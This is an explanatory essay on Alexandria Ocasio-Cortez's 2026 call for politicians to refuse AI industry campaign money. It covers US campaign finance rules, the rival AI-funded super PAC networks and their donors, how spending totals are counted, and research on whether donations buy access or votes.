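# Ocasio-Cortez's call for politicians to refuse AI money

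## What Ocasio-Cortez asked for, and how campaign money works

Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, is among the best-known figures on her party's left. On March 26, 2026, a little over seven months before the midterm elections that would decide control of Congress, she called on politicians to refuse money from the artificial intelligence industry. The industry's donors were already spending heavily on those elections. Kofsky (2026), in *The AI industry is all in for the 2026 midterms*, reported that the developer Anthropic had announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a group that wants more regulation of AI, and that OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and his wife had put a combined $25 million into Leading the Future, which wants less. The White House had also just urged Congress to override state AI laws that the administration considers too burdensome,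 a decision those donors cared about.

### The post and the bill

Ocasio-Cortez made her call in four sentences on X, which the Latin Times (2026) reproduced in full. She began, "Politicians - especially Dems - should pledge not to take AI money." She said the industry was "buying up influence ahead of the midterms" and that Democrats who accepted its money would "lose authority and trust" while the public bore the cost. She added that the money would be "toxic anyway" because people were catching on.

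A day earlier, she and Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, had announced a bill to stop the construction of AI data centers, the large facilities where companies train and run their models. According to Marx's *Bernie and AOC Are Taking On AI* (2026), in December 2025 Sanders had become the first member of Congress to demand such a pause. The bill would halt new building and the expansion of existing sites until Congress passed laws meeting a long list of conditions. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Sanders's office, groups these under safety, a share of the economic gains for workers, and protection from higher utility bills and environmental harm. The conditions are stricter than that summary suggests. Fox News, citing a copy of the bill, reported that the government would have to review and approve AI products before their release,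 and that communities would have to be able to reject data centers that affected them. The bill would also ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable rules.

Few people expected the bill to pass, as most lawmakers of both parties had rejected the idea, according to Daly's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026). Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version only in late June, with nine cosponsors, who are listed in her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The idea has since gained support. On November 17, after Democrats had won both chambers, a group of current and incoming House members urged Congress to pass the bill, according to the Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, called for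 a moratorium the same month, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026).

The pledge and the bill are separate proposals, and a politician who opposes the bill's moratorium may still want to return the industry's checks. Fox News (2026) reported that Justin Pearson, a Tennessee state representative then running for Congress, answered Ocasio-Cortez's post about the pledge with "Yes!!!!!!!!" The same story quotes John Fetterman, a Democratic senator from Pennsylvania, who wrote that "A moratorium is China First," but he was objecting to the bill. He posted the comment on March 25, a day before Ocasio-Cortez first mentioned a pledge, and attached a headline about the data center bill (Latin Times, 2026). Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, was also referring to the bill when he called the initiative "idiocy." These early reactions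 therefore include one clear endorsement of the pledge and no argument against it from either senator.

### One request and the reasons for it

Ocasio-Cortez asked politicians only to pledge not to take AI money. She argued that the industry is buying influence, that Democrats who accept its money will lose authority and trust as the public suffers, and that the money will become a political liability for those who have it. She did not say how the public would suffer. In the bill's announcement the day before, she had mentioned inflated electric bills, government surveillance and sexual deepfakes, so she probably meant harms like these.

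These reasons are independent of each other. If the money buys influence, voters have a reason to want their representatives to refuse it, but a candidate who cares mainly about winning does not, since the candidate gets a better-funded campaign and other people bear the harm. If the prediction that the money will turn toxic is right, refusing it is in the candidate's own interest, even if the candidate doubts that a donation ever changed a vote in Congress. But if the money clearly lost candidates votes, campaigns would drop it without signing a pledge. A pledge therefore matters most when the money still helps the person who takes it, or when nobody yet knows whether it does.

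The post also left out nearly everything a campaign would need to comply. Ocasio-Cortez did not define AI money, which could cover a check from a technology company's political committee, fifty dollars from a programmer, or an advertisement from a group the candidate has never spoken to. She offered no pledge to sign, and she proposed nobody to check on signers and no penalty for breaking the promise. Other people later wrote pledges and collected names. As late as October 1, Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, was still calling on all Democrats to reject the money, according to Common Dreams' *Stand With the People* (2026). It would be unfair to make much of the missing definitions in a short post. But the word "take" obscures a difficulty, because under American law much of the money that helps a candidate never reaches the candidate.

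### Money that a campaign receives

The simplest kind is a direct contribution, a gift to the candidate's own campaign. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces the campaign finance laws and publishes the filings, adjusts some contribution limits for inflation every two years. The figures below, for the 2026 elections, come from the FEC's *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025).

| Donor | To a candidate's campaign, per election | To a PAC, per year | To a national party committee, per year | To each special account of a national party, per year |
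|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | $3,500 | $5,000 | $44,300 | $132,900 |
| A multicandidate PAC | $5,000 | $5,000 | $15,000 | $45,000 |

The limit applies separately to the primary and the general election, so one person can give a candidate $7,000 across the two. The special accounts pay for party conventions, recounts and other legal proceedings, and headquarters buildings.

A PAC, or political action committee, is a group that raises limited donations and gives limited sums to candidates. It qualifies as a "multicandidate" PAC, with a higher limit on what it can give, once it has been registered for six months, received money from at least 51 people and given to at least five candidates. Corporations may not give their own funds to federal candidates, but they may set up a corporate PAC and pay its running costs. The money this PAC gives to candidates must come from people with a tie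 to the company, chiefly its shareholders, executives and managers, and their families. "Corporate PAC money" is therefore a slightly misleading name for donations that the company organizes but individuals fund. Employees can also give their own money directly to candidates.

Many members of Congress also control a leadership PAC, which the FEC's *Political Action Committees (PACs)* defines as a committee that a candidate or officeholder sets up or controls but that is not part of the campaign. Politicians use these committees mainly to support other candidates. A pledge that covered only the campaign would still let a member accept an AI executive's check through the leadership PAC, while a pledge to refuse all AI money would not.

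All of this money goes to a campaign that the politician controls. The campaign can decline a contribution or return one it has already deposited.

### Money that goes through the party

The law on party committees changed in the middle of the 2026 campaign. Each major party has three national committees, one for the party as a whole and one each for its Senate and House campaigns, and each committee has its own contribution limits. A party may give a candidate a limited amount of money directly. It may also pay for advertising that it plans with the candidate, which lawyers call a coordinated expenditure. Until the summer of 2026, the law capped that spending too. A national party could spend between $65,300 and $130,600 in coordination with a House candidate, depending on the state, and between $130,600 and $4,071,800 with a Senate candidate.

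On June 30 the Supreme Court struck down those caps 6–3 in *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026). Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that the caps violated the First Amendment's protection of speech. Parties may now spend as much as they like in coordination with their candidates. The limits in the table above remain in force, as does the earmarking rule, which treats a gift to the party as a gift to a particular candidate if the donor directs it to that candidate.

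An AI investor may give to a party's House committee in the hope of helping a favored candidate, as long as the money is not earmarked. The majority said explicitly that giving with this hope does not circumvent the limits, because the party decides where the money goes. Justice Elena Kagan, in dissent, thought this naive. According to the law firm Rock Fusco & Connelly, she calculated that a donor could give a party up to $500,000 to cover a candidate's expenses, but could give only $7,000 to the candidate directly. A candidate who pledged to refuse AI money could therefore turn away every AI donor and still run advertisements, planned jointly with the party, that AI donors had helped pay for. Another law firm, Covington (2026), expects the ruling to shift spending power toward the parties, which would make this route more important.

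The Court's reasoning also bears on the charge that the industry is buying influence. The majority held that Congress may restrict campaign money only to prevent quid pro quo corruption, meaning dollars in exchange for an official act, or its appearance. Influence, access and gratitude do not qualify. The majority repeated an earlier opinion's view that responsiveness to one's supporters is central to democracy. David Primo, a professor at the University of Rochester, was similarly relaxed about the AI money, telling Kofsky that the groups were trying to persuade voters, not bribe anyone, and that this "might actually be democracy functioning really well." Under the ruling, Congress may not limit spending to prevent what Ocasio-Cortez described in her post unless it amounted to outright bargains, so a voluntary promise is one of the few options left.

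### Money that never reaches the candidate

Most of the large sums go instead through super PACs, which have existed only since 2010. The Congressional Research Service's *PACs and Super PACs in Federal Election Campaigns* (2024) traces them to two court decisions in 2010. In *Citizens United v. FEC*, the Supreme Court held that corporations and unions may spend their own money on election advertising if they act independently of the candidates. In *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, a federal appeals court then reasoned that if independent spending cannot corrupt, the government has no ground for limiting contributions to groups that only spend independently. Super PACs may accept unlimited sums from people, companies and unions, but they must name their donors in public filings and may not give to candidates. A candidate may help a super PAC raise money but may ask each donor for no more than $5,000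 a year.

Super PACs mostly spend money on independent expenditures, which are communications that expressly urge people to elect or defeat an identified candidate and are made without the involvement of any candidate or party. The spender reports the cost to the FEC, and the advertisement must state who paid for it and that no candidate authorized it. The candidate who benefits does not have to report the spending, according to the FEC's *Understanding independent expenditures*.

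The FEC's *Coordinated communications* sets out three conditions that together make an advertisement coordinated with a campaign rather than independent of it. First, someone other than the campaign pays for it. Second, its content is of a kind the rules cover, such as an explicit appeal to vote for a candidate, or any mention of a House or Senate candidate that runs in the candidate's own district or state within 90 days of an election. Third, the payer and the campaign have had a specified kind of contact. A "request or suggestion" from the candidate is enough, as is the candidate's material involvement in decisions about the advertisement's content, audience or timing, or a substantial discussion in which the campaign's plans or needs come up. Information passed through a shared consultant or a former employee can also meet this condition. The two sides need not have agreed on anything.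 An advertisement that meets all three conditions counts as a contribution to the campaign, which is subject to the usual limits and is illegal if a corporation paid for it.

In practice, super PACs are less independent of candidates than the ban on coordination suggests. A super PAC may take guidance from a candidate's speeches, press releases and website, because the rules exempt most uses of public information. Enforcement is also weak. *PACs, Super PACs and More*, a guide by the Campaign Legal Center, which advocates stricter rules, says that illegal coordination is common in both parties and that the FEC has never fined a super PAC for it.

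The same guide explains dark money groups, which are nonprofits, usually organized under section 501(c)(4) or 501(c)(6) of the tax code, that may raise unlimited sums without publicly naming their donors. Elections cannot be their primary purpose, which many lawyers read as allowing them to devote just under half of their spending to politics. They can buy advertisements themselves or give to a super PAC, whose filing then shows the nonprofit's name but not its donors' names. Public First Action works this way. Anthropic chose to announce its $20 million, but a spokesperson told Kofsky that the group had raised about $50 million and does not disclose its donors.

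If an AI executive gives $3,500 to a campaign and $1 million to a super PAC that supports the same candidate, the campaign can return only the $3,500, because the super PAC holds the rest. The candidate may object in public, but the super PAC can ignore the objection, and calling the super PAC to discuss which advertisements should run and when may itself be coordination. By early April, a committee with links to Leading the Future had spent more than $700,000 to support Chris Gober, a Republican running for the House in Texas. A PAC could have given his campaign at most $5,000 for that contest. By late September, AI developers, executives and investors had given over $180 million to super PACs and dark money groups, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). No candidate could have returned that money or stopped the advertisements it paid for,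 even after taking a pledge.

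## Deciding which money counts as AI money

Anyone who wants to act on Ocasio-Cortez's call must first decide which donors count as AI donors. Two rival networks that want different laws raised most of the large sums for the 2026 elections. Meta has its own committees for state races, and investors have written personal checks to politicians in both parties. Some OpenAI employees have promised money to a rival of the group that OpenAI's president helped fund.

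### Leading the Future

Leading the Future, the largest of the networks, launched in August 2025. Its organizers expected to raise $100 million from AI executives and investors, according to the Brennan Center, a law institute at New York University that studies money in politics. The main super PAC collects the large gifts and passes money to two others: Think Big, which works in Democratic races, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. The main super PAC sent each $10 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. It has also funded Build American AI, a dark money group.

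The super PAC reported raising $50.3 million in 2025. The news site NOTUS found that $50 million of this came from four people, who gave $12.5 million each: OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman; his wife, Anna; and Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The firm and its founders gave another $25 million in the first quarter of 2026. They were the only donors that quarter, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*.

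The network says it exists to fight policies that would hold back innovation, slow the spread of AI's benefits or let China take the lead, according to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026). It wants one national set of rules. Josh Vlasto, who helps lead the network, argued in CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) that Congress should act now, while the technology is young and spreading fast. He denied that the network opposes state laws as such, and pointed to its support for New York's RAISE Act, which requires AI companies to report safety incidents. But the network backed that law only after the governor pressed legislators to weaken its reporting rules and penalties.

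The Brockmans had given Leading the Future $25 million when Fortune (2026) put the figure at $50 million in August. Leading the Future had announced $25 million from them for 2025 and another $25 million for early 2026, but the second installment never came. In June Brockman told OpenAI's staff that he had "no plans to donate more at this time," according to Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*. Bloomberg Government's *Schwarzman, OpenAI’s Brockman Boost $102 Million Trump War Chest* (2026) reported that Brockman had also given $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump. That gift makes the mistake easier to make, because the two gifts total $50 million, but only half of that went to an AI group.

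### Public First and Anthropic's two gifts

Public First has a nonprofit, Public First Action, at the top instead of a super PAC. Former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). It has ties to three super PACs. One, also called Public First, works with both parties, while Jobs and Democracy PAC backs Democrats and Defending Our Values PAC backs Republicans.

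At the end of June, Public First Action's organizers said they had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). The public knows the source of only a small part. In the second quarter, the nonprofit sent nearly $10 million from unnamed donors to Jobs and Democracy PAC. The Public First super PAC does name its donors, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million, and employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

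Public First Action wants states to keep their authority over AI. The Texas Tribune reported that the group also wants legal protection for whistleblowers and a requirement that companies building advanced AI tell the authorities beforehand what they are doing. Carson told CNBC that AI has great benefits and great dangers, and that companies cannot simply release powerful models "into the wild with no government concern." He said preempting state laws would be natural as part of a comprehensive federal law. The two networks are therefore closer than their advertising suggests, and they mainly disagree about what Congress must enact before it overrides the states.

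Anthropic has given Public First Action $40 million in two gifts of $20 million each, announced on February 12 (Anthropic, 2026) and July 21 (Anthropic, 2026). Most reports that mention a single gift predate the second. For instance, Axios correctly reported on June 30 that the company had given nothing since February.

Many people misunderstood the conditions on Anthropic's money. The company's February announcement mentioned no restriction on election use, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) treated the gift as support for candidates. In April a company spokesperson told Transformer, a publication about AI policy, that Anthropic had barred the recipient, Public First Action, from using the money to influence federal elections. According to Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections*, the company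 disclosed this only after the publication asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors. The July announcement described a broader restriction, under which Public First Action may not use either gift to influence the election of any candidate for federal, state or local office.

Even so, the money can help in a campaign. Public First Action ran ads saying that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asking voters to call him about AI safeguards. As Transformer pointed out, such an ad may count as education under tax law because it does not tell anyone how to vote. The money can also help indirectly. The nonprofit is expected to keep its political spending below half of the total, so each dollar of Anthropic's money that it spends on education lets it spend almost a dollar of someone else's money on elections. The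 full $40 million could allow nearly $40 million in political spending from donors the public may never be able to identify.

### Meta, executives and employees

Meta has concentrated on state politics. An unsigned tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), lists $45 million in a committee called American Tech Excellence and $20 million in a California committee. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* cites a New York Times report of the same $65 million total. Two smaller committees did the early spending. Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign* reports that Forge the Future Project supported Republicans in Texas and Making Our Tomorrow supported Democrats in Illinois. Candidates for Congress will see little of this money, but a state legislator in Texas or California would have good reason to sign a pledge that names Meta.

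Company PACs used to be one of the industry's main channels, along with executives' own donations. They matter less now because the law caps their contributions but not super PAC spending. Executives still contribute directly. Follow the Crypto, a tracker of technology money, found $30,334 from people at Andreessen Horowitz in the campaign account of Jason Smith, a Republican representative from Missouri. Andreessen, Horowitz and their partner Chris Dixon each gave him $7,000, the legal maximum. The firm's people also gave $28,500 to the leadership PAC of Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona. Andreessen Horowitz invests heavily in both cryptocurrency and AI, so outsiders can't be certain which industry these donations were meant to help.

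Ordinary employees do not necessarily share their employers' politics. Stan reported that in July some OpenAI staff pledged more than $200,000 in total to the Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that wants strong safety rules and opposes what it considers attempts by AI billionaires to buy elections. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI says that the Brockmans gave to Leading the Future in a personal capacity and that the company does not direct the group.

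For some groups, it is impossible to tell whether the money comes from the industry. Bloomberg Government's *Group Plans $100 Million Midterm Effort to Back Trump AI Agenda* (2026) reported on the Innovation Council, led by a former White House aide. The group plainly exists to promote the administration's AI policy, but because it is a nonprofit, a candidate who benefits from its spending may never learn who funded it.

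### Why the published totals differ

Trackers disagree about how much the AI industry has given because they disagree about who belongs to it. *Beneficiaries*, from the researcher Molly White's Tech Influence Watch, tracks contributions from AI companies, their executives and their investors to federal recipients of every kind. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, counts the money that particular groups have raised in *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs* (2026). CNBC relied on what the two main networks said about their own fundraising.

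| Source | As of | Total | What the total covers | Gifts to Trump's committees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tech Influence Watch | Running total, undated | Over $207 million | Gifts from tracked AI donors to 851 federal recipients | Included, $42 million |
| Tech Oversight Project | June 12, 2026 | Over $237 million | Money raised by 17 groups | Apparently left out |
| CNBC | End of June 2026 | Over $200 million | Money the two main networks said they had raised | Left out |
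| Campaign Legal Center | September 29, 2026 | Over $180 million | Gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to the industry's super PACs and dark money groups | Apparently left out |

The totals differ partly because CNBC's and the Tech Oversight Project's predate Anthropic's second gift. But the most recent of the dated totals is also the lowest, so most of the difference must come from what each organization counted.

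White's total is much smaller under a narrower definition of AI money. Excluding the $42 million for Trump lowers it from $207 million to $165 million. Also excluding the $23.8 million for Fairshake, a super PAC that promotes cryptocurrency, lowers it to about $141 million. The committees she labels as AI groups received only about $104 million, including $75.1 million for Leading the Future. Most of the rest of the $207 million went to party committees, candidates and groups with broader aims. Tech Influence Watch's *Frequently asked questions* explains that White includes such gifts because she wants to follow the industry's money wherever it goes.

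CNBC's figure has a different weakness, because it includes money that never arrived. Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, when its main super PAC had reported $50.3 million. The larger number probably included second installments of $25 million that Andreessen Horowitz and the Brockmans had each promised. Only Andreessen Horowitz paid. The remaining $25 million or so may have gone to the nonprofit arm or may also have been pledges. Adding Public First's $80 million to the $125 million gives $205 million, or $180 million without the Brockmans' unpaid installment.

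The Campaign Legal Center's total is also $180 million, but probably by coincidence. The Center counted gifts from the industry, while most of Public First's money comes from unnamed donors. The total equals $75 million for Leading the Future plus $40 million from Anthropic and $65 million from Meta, although the Center may have calculated it differently. Meta's money could also explain why the Tech Oversight Project's total is the highest. That group uses tax records and other public sources as well as FEC data, so it can include state committees, and Meta's $65 million is larger than the gap between the group's total and CNBC's.

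Other definitions give figures even further apart. The Nation (2026) reached $321 million in May by counting cryptocurrency money along with AI money. In *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge*, the watchdog group Public Citizen counted only gifts from for-profit corporations to super PACs, which excludes the Brockmans' personal donations. These figures all measure donations, and much of that money never paid for an advertisement in a congressional race. By the election, AI super PACs had spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026).

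### Where a pledge could draw the line

The narrowest pledge asks politicians to reject one group, the super PAC Leading the Future. It comes from Bleeding the Future's *Stop AI From Buying Our Elections*, a campaign by the organizers of a ChatGPT boycott. The campaign's sign-up form, Action Network's *No AI money in politics*, makes the same request despite its broader title. The organizers argue that Leading the Future is the largest AI super PAC, that it pools the money of major Trump donors, and that its agenda is the worst. Naming a single target also makes the pledge easy to understand and check. But super PACs already cannot give to candidates, so a signer could publicly reject Leading the Future and still accept $7,000 from each of its founders.

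A list of companies would cover more of the money that campaigns receive. White's criteria are a reasonable start. She tracks companies that build or deploy AI models or run data centers, along with the funds that substantially back them, and she includes Google and Oracle because they are very active in the field. A campaign treasurer can compare such a list with the employer a donor reports, but this can badly misstate who is giving. Tech Influence Watch's *Companies* attributes 25 percent of $199 million in company giving to OpenAI. That is about $50 million, almost exactly what the Brockmans gave to Leading the Future and MAGA Inc., so the figure mostly reflects one couple's donations rather than giving by OpenAI's staff in general.

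The Campaign Legal Center defines the industry more broadly, to include AI chip makers, companies such as Palantir that build AI systems for businesses and government agencies, and the investors and executives behind all these companies. This definition fits the complaint that an industry is trying to write its own rules, and it covers new companies that a fixed list would miss. But it is hard to apply, because more and more companies sell products that use AI, and a candidate would have to decide case by case whether a software firm or an electricity supplier counts as part of the industry.

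A rule against donations from anyone with a financial stake in AI best fits the reason people distrust the money. It would clearly cover Andreessen. His firm put about 40 percent of its new capital in 2026 into AI, and he sits on Meta's board, according to the Revolving Door Project, a group that investigates corporate influence. Taken literally, though, the rule would also cover a retired teacher whose pension fund owns shares in Nvidia, so it needs a threshold, such as a senior position at an AI company or a large investment in one.

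Most campaigns would do best to refuse money from the PACs of listed companies and personal gifts from those companies' executives, directors and major investors, but accept money from ordinary employees. White similarly tracks executives, senior employees and major investors whose gifts seem connected to their role in the industry, and hides the identities of people who appear to be neither executives nor senior staff. Transformer's *About This Tracker*, by contrast, describes matching individual donors to AI companies by the employer they report. This is useful for finding patterns, but as a rule for refusing money, it would treat the OpenAI employees who support the Guardrails Alliance as if they were acting for OpenAI.

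### Money from a company that asks for regulation

Anthropic is the hardest case for any of these rules because it sells AI but also asks for laws that would restrict companies like itself. In its July announcement, it calls for governments to be able to verify companies' safety claims, impose civil penalties, and slow or block models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. Anthropic argues that such laws would bring it more scrutiny. It also says that transparency rules should apply only to developers of the most powerful models, so that smaller competitors would avoid the burden. It complains that vast sums have gone to groups that oppose such rules, while few organized efforts support them. A politician who wants strong AI laws could reasonably conclude that refusing Anthropic's support would mainly benefit Leading the Future.

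White does not accept the distinction. In Tech Influence Watch's *About*, she argues that the efforts of groups claiming to champion safety often serve to disadvantage competitors. Her tracker labels both the Public First committees and American Mission as supporters of the AI industry. Her argument has some merit, since a testing requirement costs less for a company that already runs the tests, and the tighter chip export controls that Anthropic supports would hold back its Chinese rivals. But Anthropic's proposals would bind Anthropic too, and a company that cared only about its profits would be unlikely to ask the government to take the power to block its products. Anthropic's motives are probably mixed, and a legislator has no good way to separate them.

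The case for refusing the money does not depend on those motives. Anthropic has interests beyond the laws it supports. For example, it needs enormous amounts of computing power, and the priorities in its two announcements do not include a halt to data centers. A representative who owed her seat to Anthropic's donors might find it easier to vote for transparency than for the bill that Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders proposed. Support from Public First also does not guarantee that a candidate shares its stated aims. By mid-March, Defending Our Values PAC had spent about $234,000 to support Alex Mealer, a Republican running for the House in Texas. Public First Action says it wants to preserve the states' authority, but Mealer told The Texas Tribune that she wanted uniform national rules and hoped to help enact Trump's AI framework, which calls for preemption.

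Whether a politician should refuse money from Anthropic's side therefore depends on why they refuse Leading the Future's. Someone who objects to Leading the Future's policies can consistently accept help from a group with better ones, and Bleeding the Future's pledge allows this. Ocasio-Cortez objected to an industry buying influence, and her post made no exception for companies whose policies she might prefer. A politician who signs a pledge for her reason should refuse both sides' money. Anthropic has already barred the use of its corporate gifts to elect anyone, so refusing its side's money means returning checks from its executives and turning away support from Public First's super PACs as far as the law allows.

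## Judging whether the money buys influence

Ocasio-Cortez's charge that the industry is "buying up influence" could mean several things. AI donors might get friendlier people elected, get meetings with members of Congress that other people can't get, or persuade a sitting member to vote differently on a bill. They might also frighten members who took no money from them, since anyone who crosses the industry risks facing millions of dollars in hostile advertising. Refusing contributions does more to limit donors' influence over meetings and votes than to limit the other two, because donors elect allies and frighten critics mainly through super PACs.

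Each effect would leave different evidence.

| Possible effect | What would show it | Why it is hard to show |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing who wins | Candidates with the money do better than similar candidates without it | Donors like to back candidates who are already ahead |
| Gaining access | Officials meet donors more readily than similar people who do not donate | Officials also like meeting people who share their views |
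| Changing votes | Members vote differently from how they would have voted without the money | Donors give to members who already agree with them |
| Deterring critics | Members drop or soften proposals after the industry attacks a colleague | A member who keeps quiet leaves no record, and the industry spends nothing |

Most of these difficulties arise because donors choose whom to support, so comparing donations with votes proves very little. If an industry gives mainly to politicians who already agree with it, they will vote its way even if the money changed nothing. If it gives mainly to wavering members instead, they may vote its way less often than allies who received nothing, even though the money influenced them.

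### The strategy that AI donors copied from crypto

The AI donors' plan comes from Fairshake, a super PAC funded by cryptocurrency companies and their investors. White, in *I'm launching Tech Influence Watch as AI follows crypto into politics*, puts the industry's spending on the 2024 elections at more than $130 million. (CNBC's figure of $200 million is probably closer to what Fairshake raised.)

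Fairshake first raised more money than its critics could match, and any politician could see the total in its public filings. It then spent heavily against a few prominent opponents, mainly Sherrod Brown, the Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. White reports that Fairshake spent $40 million to defeat him and that Ohio voters never saw an ad about crypto policy. The ads instead promised that Brown's Republican challenger, Bernie Moreno, would create factory jobs and keep state tax money away from illegal immigrants.

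In other races, Fairshake spent smaller sums on friendly candidates in both parties, many of them likely to win anyway. This gave the industry allies whichever party won, and a string of victories to cite. The Democrats it supported included Elissa Slotkin and Ruben Gallego, who won Senate seats and later voted for landmark crypto legislation, according to NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*. The industry also told politicians how to earn its support. Semafor's *Did crypto get unlikely help becoming a campaign kingmaker?* reports that crypto firms choose candidates partly by using grades from the advocacy group Stand With Crypto, which planned to grade sitting members for 2026 mainly on their votes.

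The industry got much of what it wanted. In July 2025 President Trump signed the GENIUS Act, which set federal rules for stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value. It is less clear how much of this Fairshake caused. Trump carried Ohio by about 11 points in 2024 and Brown lost there by fewer than four, so Brown might have lost even without the ads. Fairshake also opposed Katie Porter, who lost California's Senate primary to Adam Schiff, but Semafor points out that the pro-Israel group AIPAC had given $5 million to a super PAC supporting Schiff. Whether these defeats deter other politicians, though, depends more on whether they believe Fairshake caused them than on whether it did.

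Some politicians came to connect their votes with the money. Axios' *GOP to crypto* (2026) reports that Republicans who had promoted the industry's bills were furious in May that Fairshake, with $165 million available, had not yet said which races it would enter. Many of them would probably have supported crypto without the money, but they would have had no reason to be angry if they had seen no link between their votes and the fund.

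Leading the Future uses Fairshake's method and some of its people. Josh Vlasto, who helps lead it, has long advised Fairshake. According to White, Chris Lehane, a consultant who helped establish Fairshake, is now an OpenAI executive and one of the people behind Leading the Future. The group also followed Fairshake's model in choosing its first target, Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member and former engineer at the data company Palantir. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and he lost the Democratic primary.

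Leading the Future accepted the weakened final version of the RAISE Act but still attacked Bores, a legislator who had wanted a stronger one. The attack makes sense both as a warning to others and as an attempt to keep a determined regulator out of Congress, where Bores said he wanted to write more AI rules. Brad Carson, who runs the rival Public First network, believes that lawmakers are afraid. He told NOTUS that his goal was to show them they need not fear that "the Death Star is gonna show up at your doorstep" if they take up AI policy. Carson raises money to counter that threat, so he has a reason to overstate it. But his network also makes the threat weaker than Fairshake's was, because a candidate whom Leading the Future attacks may now receive millions of dollars in support, as Bores did.

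### What the Campaign Legal Center documented and what it inferred

In its September study, the Campaign Legal Center makes much the same charge as Ocasio-Cortez. It documents who gave the money and how closely the donors' methods follow the crypto industry's. According to the study, AI donors began giving heavily in late 2024, after Trump dropped the customary limits on donations for his inauguration. They gave first to his incoming administration and later turned to Congress. The Center describes an "open effort" to elect candidates who favor the donors' policies. The donors' own statements support that description of Leading the Future, but it fits Anthropic's corporate gifts poorly, because Anthropic has barred the use of that money to elect anyone.

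The Center goes further when it writes that the gifts to Trump produced "returns" and that corporations "tend to get the policies they bought and paid for." These are inferences about cause, and the timing fits them. In late 2025 Trump acted against state AI laws and allowed Nvidia to sell advanced chips to China, and NOTUS counts both as major wins for the industry. But Trump was already inclined toward light regulation. He had promised during the 2024 campaign, before the donations the Center describes, to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI. Nobody can observe what he would have done without the donations.

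The Center also cites a Gallup poll in which 70 percent of Americans opposed the construction of data centers in their area, and it argues that the industry's money is drowning out such concerns. Officials can disregard a poll for other reasons, such as hopes for jobs and tax revenue. The Center is also an advocate in this dispute. In May it filed a complaint with the FEC alleging that two of Leading the Future's super PACs had hidden their spending behind shell companies (*AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges*, 2026). Its account of what the donations achieved depends partly on its opinions, though its donation figures do not.

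### What donors get from Congress

The strongest research concerns access. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, by Kalla and Broockman, reports a randomized experiment, which avoids the problem that donors tend to give to politicians who already favor them. In the summer of 2013 CREDO Action, a liberal group, asked 191 House offices for meetings about a bill to ban a chemical. All the attendees would be local members of the group who had donated to political campaigns. The emails described them as "local campaign donors" to a randomly chosen third of the offices and as "local constituents" to the rest. The requests were otherwise the same, and they did not claim that anyone had given to the representative being asked.

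When the email mentioned donors, 12.5 percent of offices offered a meeting with the representative or the chief of staff, compared with 2.4 percent when it mentioned only constituents. For any senior official, the figures were 18.8 and 5.5 percent. Few offices offered the most senior meetings (about 8 out of 64 against 3 out of 127), but Kalla and Broockman calculated that chance would produce such a gap less than one time in a hundred. About half the offices in each group offered a meeting of some kind, but the donors met more senior people.

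The experiment provides little evidence about votes. Only nine representatives added their names to the bill during the study, in equal proportions across the two groups, and the House never voted on it. Writing for the Scholars Strategy Network, the researchers argue that if ordinary donors get extra access this easily, very large donors must get far more. They are probably right, though OpenAI's president could surely get a meeting about AI without donating, because members want to hear from the people who build it. A representative who signs a pledge will probably keep meeting with those people.

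In *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez sent public-records requests to local governments in five states and found no advantage for donors. But officials are legally required to answer those requests, while a representative has limited time and can choose who gets it.

If access regularly led to favorable policy, companies should profit from it, so several economists have looked for those profits in share prices. Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch summarized the largest such study in a brief for the Cato Institute. They examined nearly 19,000 elections and nearly 3,000 firms over more than three decades, focusing on races so close that luck largely decided them. If donations buy favors, a firm's shares should do better when its candidate barely wins than when its candidate barely loses. They found no difference and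 could rule out an average gain of more than 0.3 percent of a firm's value from one additional supported official. *Campaign Finance Regulations and the Return on Investment from Contributions* similarly found that major rulings on campaign money did not appear to change the share prices of the firms they affected.

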